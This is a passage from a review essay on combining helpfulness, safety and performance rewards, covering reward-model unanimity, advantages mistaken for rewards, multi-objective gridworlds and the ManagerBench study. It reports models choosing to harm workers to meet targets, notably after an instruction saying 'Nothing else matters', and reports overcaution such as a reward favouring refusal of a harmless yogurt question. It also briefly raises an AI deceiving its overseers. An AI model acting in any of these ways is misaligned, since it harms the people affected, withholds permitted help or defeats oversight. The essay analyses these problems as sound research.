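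| Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with the cautious score described below | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy but still preferred the jailbroken answer a quarter of the time. The researchers attribute this preference to the Borda count, which can let a jailbroken answer's helpfulness outweigh its harm.

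HH-RLHF is convenient for studying this conflict because it labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used it to train 54 reward models on single and mixed objectives. But the helpfulness and harmlessness halves also contain different kinds of prompts, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats as a confounder. That paper tests reward models on a version of the dataset that adds synthetic harmlessness labels to the helpfulness half and synthetic helpfulness labels to the harmlessness half.

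The confounding matters for the 25.1% figure because the Borda theorem assumes that any pair of answers could receive either kind of label. In HH-RLHF, the prompt partly predicts which criterion was used, and many jailbreak prompts look harmless. The combined model may therefore have scored answers to some jailbreaks by the helpfulness criterion instead of averaging the two criteria.

Harmlessness labels can also mislead a model when used alone. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward trained on HH-RLHF that favours refusing to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A separate reward model, held out of training, penalises the same refusal. The problem doesn't arise on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts are actually harmful. A model that learns mainly from prompts that should be refused may learn to reward refusing any prompt.

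The cautious score in the table comes from a method that predicts a range of possible utilities for each answer. If the labels conflict about an answer, its range is wide. Siththaranjan and colleagues rank answers by the first percentile of the range, so an answer has to do well under both criteria to score highly. This score is still a scalar reward, and computing it doesn't require knowing which criterion each judge used. Ranking this way roughly halved the combined model's preference for jailbroken answers and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points.

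The same method can detect mixed criteria. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both sets of labels combined.

### When linear rewards overrule everyone

A reward model should at least satisfy unanimity, which means giving a higher reward to any answer that is both more helpful and less harmful than another. A linear reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and training sets only the weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear reward models can violate unanimity.

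In a version of their counterexample, the features are detail and clarity. Helpfulness is detail plus clarity, and harmlessness is minus detail.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helpfulness ranks the answers A, B, C, and harmlessness ranks them C, B, A. If 11 of every 15 labels are about helpfulness, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are 0.69 for detail and 0 for clarity. The clarity weight is 0 because the labels rank A above B exactly as often as they rank B above C, and any weight on clarity would widen the gap between B and C without changing the gap between A and B.

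Suppose answer D has 0.01 less detail than C and 0.02 more clarity. D is 0.01 better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but its reward is about 0.007 lower. Ge and colleagues also add comparisons like this, where both criteria favor the same answer, to the training data by including a near-copy of every answer. The copies barely change the weights, because C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss.

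The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and most other convex losses, but it depends on rewards being linear. If every answer can have its own score and every pair is equally common, the Borda count applies, and it always respects unanimity.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the reward's weights. When judges disagree, large weights increase the loss because they make the reward confidently wrong about somebody's choices. The fit therefore uses its limited weight to match comparisons that are common or that involve large differences in features. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle, such as helpfulness, as a voter. Unanimity matters more here than with a crowd of labellers, because two or three principles often agree.

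More flexible rewards don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. Their polynomial counterexample needs 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, and a large enough model can respect unanimity on any particular counterexample. The proofs rely on answers placed at carefully chosen points, so they don't show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

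### What the repairs cost

Hollender and Kraiczy propose fixing this by changing the data. A linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, all the feature differences are the same size, and at least two voters have different priorities. Engineers can equalise the sizes by dividing each feature difference by its length before training. Covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

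Even then, the reward may go against the majority without unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51% of the labels were about helpfulness, strict majority rule would ignore harmlessness whenever the two conflicted, and a compromise might be better.

Ge and colleagues instead replace the training loss with a voting rule. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining answer that beats the most others in majority votes. It skips an answer for that place if no linear reward could then produce the ranking without overruling a unanimous preference. If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can reproduce, the rule returns that ranking. But the method requires that a linear reward could reproduce each voter's own ranking.

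Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and measure how much correction a linear reward needs. They allow each answer's score its own correction, called slack, and look for the smallest total needed to satisfy unanimity and as many majority preferences as cycles allow.

For the ambiguous virology question, the designers ranked the overview first, then the single sentence, then the laboratory protocol. If detail is the only feature, with values of 0 for the sentence, 1 for the overview and 2 for the protocol, a linear reward can never put the overview first. With a weight of −0.005, the sentence scores 0, the overview −0.005 and the protocol −0.01. Adding slack of 0.015 to the overview's score gives the designers' order with a gap of 0.01 between neighbours, and no smaller total slack can achieve those gaps.

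Slack doesn't help with new answers, because nobody has calculated a correction for them. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also tried a version that penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested both versions on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a public question. The table shows how often the linear part alone reversed the groups' preferences.

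| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus a penalty for misses | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The repair needed little slack, about 0.002 in total, though the required gap between scores was only 0.00001. Both new methods also ran faster than the ordinary fit. But the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they used for fitting, and with 768 features for 2,000 statements, a linear reward has a lot of flexibility to match them. The results don't show whether its scores would agree with unanimous preferences on new statements.

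### Rewards that are really advantages

A reward model can also fit people's choices well but learn something other than a reward. In robotics, researchers often show people two short clips of behaviour and assume that the viewers prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a delivery robot gets −1 for every step until it arrives. In one clip it takes two steps towards the customer, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips total −2, but nearly everyone would prefer the first.

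Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, assume that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. In reinforcement learning, the optimal advantage of an action is

return from taking it and then acting optimally − return from acting optimally throughout

A step towards the customer has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to go back. The two clips therefore have regrets of 0 and 4. If an engineer fits a "reward" to such choices by assuming that people add up rewards, the fitted numbers approximate advantages.

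Mistaking exact advantages for rewards is fairly harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all the others are negative, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves optimally. It even learns faster, because each step's advantage already reflects the long-term consequences.

Fitted advantages are less reliable. Adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the comparison between two clips of equal length, so the data don't fix the best action's value at 0. If some loop has a positive total, an undiscounted agent can collect more by circling forever than by finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the fitted numbers as rewards with one that picked the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids,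 and the bias toward looping or finishing predicted which did better in 73 of those. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task moved the highest values closer to 0, but not all the way.

Knox and colleagues recommend picking the action with the highest advantage, which avoids the bias. That advice can fail when an engineer fits safety and performance separately and adds the results. For example, a robot might choose between a park route that scores 7 for both safety and performance and a canal route that leads to a fork. One branch scores 10 for safety and 0 for performance, and the other scores 0 for safety and 10 for performance.

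| Action | Safety advantage | Performance advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the park route | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Take the canal route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe branch at the fork | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Fast branch at the fork | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The canal route looks perfect on both attributes because the safety advantage is calculated as if the robot will take the safe branch, and the performance advantage as if it will take the fast one. A robot that picks the highest sum of the two advantages takes the canal route and gets a total of 10, instead of 14 on the park route. Treating the advantages as rewards and adding them over the whole trip ranks the routes correctly, with −6 for the park route and −10 for the canal route.

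The same error could affect chatbots in long conversations. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the reward of each reply without counting later replies. If the reward is really an advantage, this is correct for a single reward model, but it can go wrong when the rewards from a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model are added together.

Advantages also depend on what the judge believes about the world. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a robot searches a grid for treasure, and a judge wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The judge therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If the robot has the correct map and learns from this choice as though the judge had it too, it assigns value to the left edge itself. A judge who wrongly believed an alley was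 free of pedestrians could mislead a delivery robot in the same way.

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions at once:

score of a clip = total reward during the clip + judge's estimate of what will follow

The judge's mistaken belief then affects the estimate but not the reward. The fitted reward provably expresses the judge's goals if some reward function can express them and the judge imagines every clip continuing according to one fixed picture of the world, even a wrong one. The method also recovers the right reward if people simply add up the rewards in each clip. A model that assumes they do this generally fails when they also think about what comes next.

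## How does an agent trained on the sum behave?

Suppose the safety and performance scores are accurate, and an agent maximises

performance + λ × safety

with a fixed weight λ. If each violation lowers the safety score by 1, the agent will commit one whenever it gains more than λ in performance. The weight is therefore the price of a violation.

Say a delivery robot loses 20 points for squeezing past a pedestrian. It will do so to save 25 points' worth of time, but not to save 15. It will take the 25-point saving every time, whether the chance comes up once a month or forty times a day, because the penalty is the same each time. If the company raises the value of time by half, the 15-point saving becomes worth 22.5 points and the robot starts squeezing past pedestrians for that too, although nobody has changed the safety score.

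Learning can have the same effect. While the robot knows only shortcuts worth up to 15 points, it commits no violations and passes every safety test. Once it discovers a shortcut worth 30, it takes that shortcut. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about fixed objectives that only approximate what the designers want. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, but an agent that is extremely good at pursuing the objective causes catastrophe.

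If designers know the most task reward that a safety violation could gain, they can set a penalty large enough that a violation never raises the total. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that search for documents to answer questions, though neither part of its reward concerns safety. The reward is the answer's accuracy plus 0.25 times the agent's progress in finding the right material, with both scored from 0 to 1. Since the progress bonus never exceeds 0.25, a fully correct answer always earns more than a completely wrong one.

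When two answers are both partly correct, the less accurate one can still earn the higher reward. An answer with an accuracy of 0.7 and progress of 0.2 earns 0.75, while one with an accuracy of 0.6 and progress of 0.9 earns 0.825. The researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved runs to see how often such reversals happened, and chose a weight of 0.25 based on the results.

The bonus also matters when all the answers to a question are equally accurate, because progress is then the only difference between them. If the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the 0.25 cancels out and progress influences training as strongly as it would with a weight of 1. A minor attribute with a tiny weight may therefore shape the model more than its designers expect on prompts where everything else is equal.

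### When a small change of weight flips the policy

The three policies from the earlier discussion of expected returns show what can happen when engineers adjust the weight on safety. Let w be that weight and 1 − w the weight on performance.

| Policy | Safety | Performance | Total at w = 0.49 | Total at w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

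Moving two percentage points of weight takes the agent from no safety to no performance. As before, no weighted sum selects the compromise.

C is on the Pareto front of these three policies, since neither of the others beats it on both attributes. But on a graph of safety against performance, it lies below the straight line from A to B. If C scored 6 on each attribute, it would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, some choice of weights makes a policy best or tied for best if and only if no random mixture of the other policies beats it on both attributes. *Scalar reward is not enough* cites concave regions of the Pareto front, like the one at C, as a basic limitation of weighted sums.

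A small benchmark about balancing needs has the same problem. It has three squares in a row, with food at one end and drink at the other. Each step on the food square adds 0.1 to the food total and takes 0.09 from the drink total. Each step on the drink square adds 0.02 to drink and takes 0.018 from food. With equal weights, the food square earns 0.01 per step and the drink square 0.002, so the agent earns the most by staying on the food square, even though its drink total falls by 90 every 1,000 steps. If the weight on drink rises from 1 to 1.1, the drink square earns more, at 0.004 per step compared with 0.001 for the food square. An agent could keep both totals from falling by spending about a sixth of its time on food and making few crossings. In simulations, an agent using the plain sum settled on one square, while agents that gave extra weight to losses visited both.

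Preferring C to A and B doesn't violate any cancellation condition, since adding the square roots of the scores gives C a total of 4 and A and B about 3.2 each. The weighted sum fails because it uses the raw scores, which makes every point of safety worth the same. For an agent that acts many times, the square root has to apply to each score's total over the whole run, so the state must again include the running totals.

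### Mixing the extremes

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that C is unnecessary. If the agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between A and B, it averages 5 for safety and 5 for performance, better than C on both. Designers who care only about averages, as in the case of the factory with an annual emissions quota, lose nothing by ignoring C.

The reply fails when every run has to be acceptable. Half the runs still have a safety score of 0, and a pedestrian who meets the robot on one of those runs doesn't benefit from the space it gave someone else on another run. In a chatbot, the same mixture would give half the users a useless refusal and the other half a dangerous answer.

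As with gambles, the order of averaging and combining matters. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley make the same distinction for trained agents in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. For example, if designers score an agent by the lower of the two attributes, averaging each attribute over outcomes and then taking the lower average can give a different score from taking the lower attribute in each outcome and then averaging.

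| Policy | Average first | Combine first |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss has the higher weighted sum in either order. If the reward for a whole run were the lower of its two totals, C would earn the highest reward. A scalar reward can therefore produce the compromise, even though a weighted sum can't. Vamplew and colleagues object that the agent would get no reward until the run ended, which makes learning slow. If rewards aren't discounted, engineers can avoid this by rewarding the change in the score at each step, as they could with a curve applied to the running total.

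An agent could also alternate within a run. A robot that makes 20 trips per shift could use A and B on alternate trips, so that every shift has the same balance of safety and performance. This helps if each shift should be judged as a whole, but if each trip should be judged separately, half the trips are still unsafe.

Even designers who are happy with a mixture of A and B can't rely on the sum to produce one. At w = 0.5, all mixtures earn the same total, as with the fixed multiplier at the crowded corner, so the sum gives no reason to prefer one over another.

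### Where training stops

If a fourth policy, D, scores 10 for both safety and performance, every weighted sum with positive weights ranks it first, as the designers do. An engineer who checks only whether the right policy ranks first would find nothing wrong with the reward.

But training may never find D. If it finds only the other three, training on the sum selects A or B, though the designers would have chosen C. This is why Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the whole ranking.

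Training on the reward can also move an agent away from a good compromise it has already reached. Suppose a small change to C loses 1 point of safety and gains 2 of performance. The equally weighted total rises from 8 to 9, so an algorithm that makes small improvements accepts the change, and it will keep accepting similar trades until they no longer raise the total. If designers stop training early because the agent seems well balanced, training it further may undo that balance.

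### Side-effect gridworlds

Researchers have compared weighted sums with other rules in small simulated worlds where they know the right behaviour. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) tested agents whose task reward left out something that mattered. The agents also received a separate safety reward for leaving their surroundings as they found them. A score hidden from the agents measured what the designers wanted.

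The safety reward at each step was the change in a measure of disturbance. Without discounting, these changes add up to the difference in that measure between the start and end of the run. An agent that opens a door and later closes it therefore gets no overall penalty.

In one grid, a direct route goes through some doors. The agent needs 6 moves if it leaves them open and 8 if it closes them behind it. Each move takes off 1 point, and the hidden score takes off 10 for a door left open. If the safety reward takes off 1 in total for leaving the doors open, closing them gives a higher weighted sum only when the weight on safety is more than 2.

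In another grid, the agent has to carry two bottles along a corridor of five squares. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three middle squares, and a dropped bottle breaks. Carrying them one at a time takes 14 steps, including picking them up. Carrying both takes 6 steps if all goes well, or 15 if the agent drops one and goes back for another after delivering the first. It drops a bottle in 27% of runs, so carrying both takes about 8.4 steps on average.

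Carrying both at once therefore saves about 5.6 points and breaks 0.27 bottles on average. The hidden penalty of 50 points per broken bottle makes the careful plan better. With a safety reward of −1 per broken bottle, a weighted sum favors the careful plan only if the weight is more than about 21. A weight of 10, which is more than enough in the grid with doors, is less than half of what is needed here.

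Vamplew and colleagues report that in some of their side-effect problems, finding a safe policy took much more tuning with single-objective agents than with multi-objective ones. The multi-objective agents used variants of strict priority. Under a typical rule, the agent first finds the actions whose expected safety reaches a threshold, then picks the one among them with the best expected performance.

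Thresholds are more sensitive than weighted sums to small estimation errors. If the threshold is 0 and the agent estimates the safety of a perfectly safe action as −0.01, it rejects the action, although the same error would hardly affect a weighted sum. The 2021 gridworld study was the first to report this problem with noisy estimates. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) returns to it and describes another problem, value function interference. For example, if an agent switches between policies A and B, its estimates can drift towards an average of (5, 5). An agent that scores policies by their lower attribute would then prefer switching between A and B over C, even though every run of the switching policy scores 0.

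Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve that makes losses count for more than gains. Their most successful version transforms each attribute's expected return x into

ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

and then adds the results. A gain of 3 is worth about 1.4, and a loss of 3 costs about 19. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated every test 100 times. With breakable bottles, the loss-averse agent learned faster than the one with a threshold. The threshold agent sometimes stalled, because it paid little attention to the task until it had secured enough safety. Both eventually performed equally well, but faster learning matters if mistakes made in training break real bottles.

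Later tests on the same grids multiplied the safety reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. The loss-averse rule beat the threshold in five of 16 cases and did worse in two. It also did badly in a grid where the agent has to push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner. When the agent could pick dropped bottles up again, multiplying the safety reward by 10 or 100 hurt the plain sum much less than it hurt the other two rules.

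These results are weaker evidence against addition than they might seem. The loss-averse rule also adds a safety score to a performance score, so the experiments mainly show that engineers may need to apply a nonlinear function to the scores before adding them. The plain sum also started with a weight of 1 on each reward, which is too low for both the doors and the breakable bottles, whereas the threshold already suited these grids. A fairer test would give each method the same amount of tuning, then move the agents to a new grid without further tuning.

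### Language-model agents with a target to meet

Language-model agents face similar conflicts when a company gives them a target. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,440 scenarios in which a model acts as a manager and must choose between two options. In one scenario, a model running a farm must beat the industry's average efficiency by 10%. One option meets the target but causes minor injuries among the workers, and the other protects the workers but misses the target.

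In 1,428 scenarios, the option that meets the target harms people. The other 1,012 are controls, in which that option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly outweighs the damage. A model that rejects the option in a control is being too cautious. The researchers count a failure to choose as a wrong answer in both sets.

The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so it is low if either rate is low. The last column below gives the plain average for comparison. All figures are percentages, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

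| Model | Avoids harming people | Meets target at objects' expense | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9 | 98.3 | 12.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.5 | 97.4 | 33.9 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 97.3 | 60.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 84.6 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87.5 | 44.1 | 58.6 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 54.4 |

Gemini ranks first by harmonic mean, while GPT-4o ranks first by plain average, so even the benchmark ranking depends on whether the scores are added. On either measure, the models that were most careful with people were also the most reluctant to damage furniture.

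The models that chose harmful options generally rated those options as more harmful. Simhi and colleagues had people and models compare the two options on a scale where 1 means that the target-meeting option is much more harmful and 4 is neutral. For the scenarios with human victims, people's average rating was 2.1. Qwen-3-8B's was 1.1, the lowest of any model, yet it chose the harmful option about 93% of the time.

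The stakes also affected the models' choices. The scenarios put either 5% or 15% of people at risk, and offered an operational gain of either 10% or 50%. With the gain fixed at 50%, every model avoided harm more often when more people were at risk. With the harm fixed at 5%, GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models caused harm more often when the gain was larger. The size of the gain hardly affected GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

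This is roughly how an agent would behave if it accepted harm in exchange for a large enough gain in task performance, but many other rules predict the same behavior. The scenarios can't test double cancellation, because that requires three levels of each attribute and they have only two. GPT-5's and Claude's choices could mean that they always put safety first, or that they would trade it only for a much larger gain than any scenario offered.

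How the models traded harm against their target also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters", Gemini's rate of avoiding harm fell from 56.0% to 0.7%, GPT-4o's from 44.1% to 9.5%, GPT-5's from 87.5% to 76.4% and Claude's from 95.9% to 89.6%. The instruction didn't change any model's training reward, so the reward alone can't have fixed the trade-off. Some of the drop may be obedience, since the instruction told the models to ignore everything else.

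These models often traded safety for performance in forced choices, but the results can't show that an additive reward was the cause. The models went through several kinds of training, and the experiment didn't compare different rewards. A reward that multiplies safety by helpfulness, or a safety limit set too loosely, could produce the same choices. So could safety training that left out managerial decisions, whatever the reward. The scenarios also pressured the models by describing the harm as small and hard to trace, threatening to shut them down if they missed the target, and saying that competitors had already chosen the harmful option.

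To isolate the effect of adding the two scores, researchers would have to train copies of one model with the same data and graders, changing only how the reward combines the scores. They would also need to try several weights for the sum, because poor results could come from a badly chosen weight rather than from adding. The scenarios should also let models propose a third option, as a good manager often would. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their format prevents this.

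### The dispute over whether scalar reward is enough

The limits of weighted sums are part of a larger argument about reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For instance, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts and memory to recover them. The paper distinguishes this hypothesis from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal.

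AlphaZero was trained to play Go with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing before the end of the game. It learned to balance influence against territory, and attack against defence, without anyone setting weights for them. This worked because those attributes matter only as means of winning. Safety and task performance usually have no final score that determines how to trade one against the other, so somebody has to decide how much each is worth.

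*Scalar reward is not enough* objects to Silver and colleagues' argument partly on safety grounds. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might eventually develop new technologies or build a corporation to collect more. The reply compares this agent to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that consumes all the world's resources to make paperclips. But the danger in both cases comes from leaving everything else out of the reward. Separate rewards for pebbles and paperclips would be no safer. Adding a safety term to a single reward could help, if the designers knew what to put in it and how heavily to weight it.

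The objection about changing circumstances is stronger. The reply's example is a self-driving car whose reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. Suppose driving faster saves 10 minutes but burns 2 extra litres of fuel, and the reward adds 1 point for each minute saved and subtracts 3 for each litre burned. Driving faster then gains a net 4 points. If the price of fuel doubles and the penalty should double with it, driving faster loses a net 2 points, but a car that learned only from the old totals will keep driving fast until engineers retrain it. A car that had learned separate estimates for time and fuel could recalculate immediately. If it had also learned good policies for other weights, it could switch to one of them.

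That car can still add its safety and performance values when it chooses an action. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert) asked whether multi-objective methods are just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. If a formula turns several values into one number, the agent is maximising that number. The commenter saw two real differences, which are that people can inspect the separate values and can change the formula while the agent is running. Both are reasons to keep safety and performance separate until the agent chooses an action, but neither is a reason against adding them then.

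For a known, fixed environment, defenders of scalar reward have a good answer to most of these problems. Engineers can try different weights until the agent behaves correctly, as they could with the doors or the bottles. If no weights work, a different scalar reward may work. Silver and colleagues note that a suitably chosen reward can in principle induce any behaviour. Rewarding each correct action, as described earlier, would produce the missing compromise if that policy picks a single action in each state.

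The answer depends on engineers recognising the right behaviour when they see it, and on the environment staying the same. An agent trained with a weight tuned on the doors will break bottles. A reward for each correct action gives no guidance in a state the engineers didn't foresee, and anyone who can list the right action in every state has little need to train an agent by trial and error.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that keeping the rewards separate generally takes more computing and that the algorithms for it are less developed. Smith and colleagues consider some relative scale between objectives unavoidable even when rewards are kept separate, and warn that an agent with many objectives may be harder to predict or may never act at all.

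*Scalar reward is not enough* proposes a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent learns a range of policies, one goes into use, and an overseer examines the results and can change the trade-off. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory and the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, the system should ask a person or shut down safely. If it has no time for either, it should act and report its decision for review. The review works only if the overseer can understand and trust the report. The paper concedes that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.
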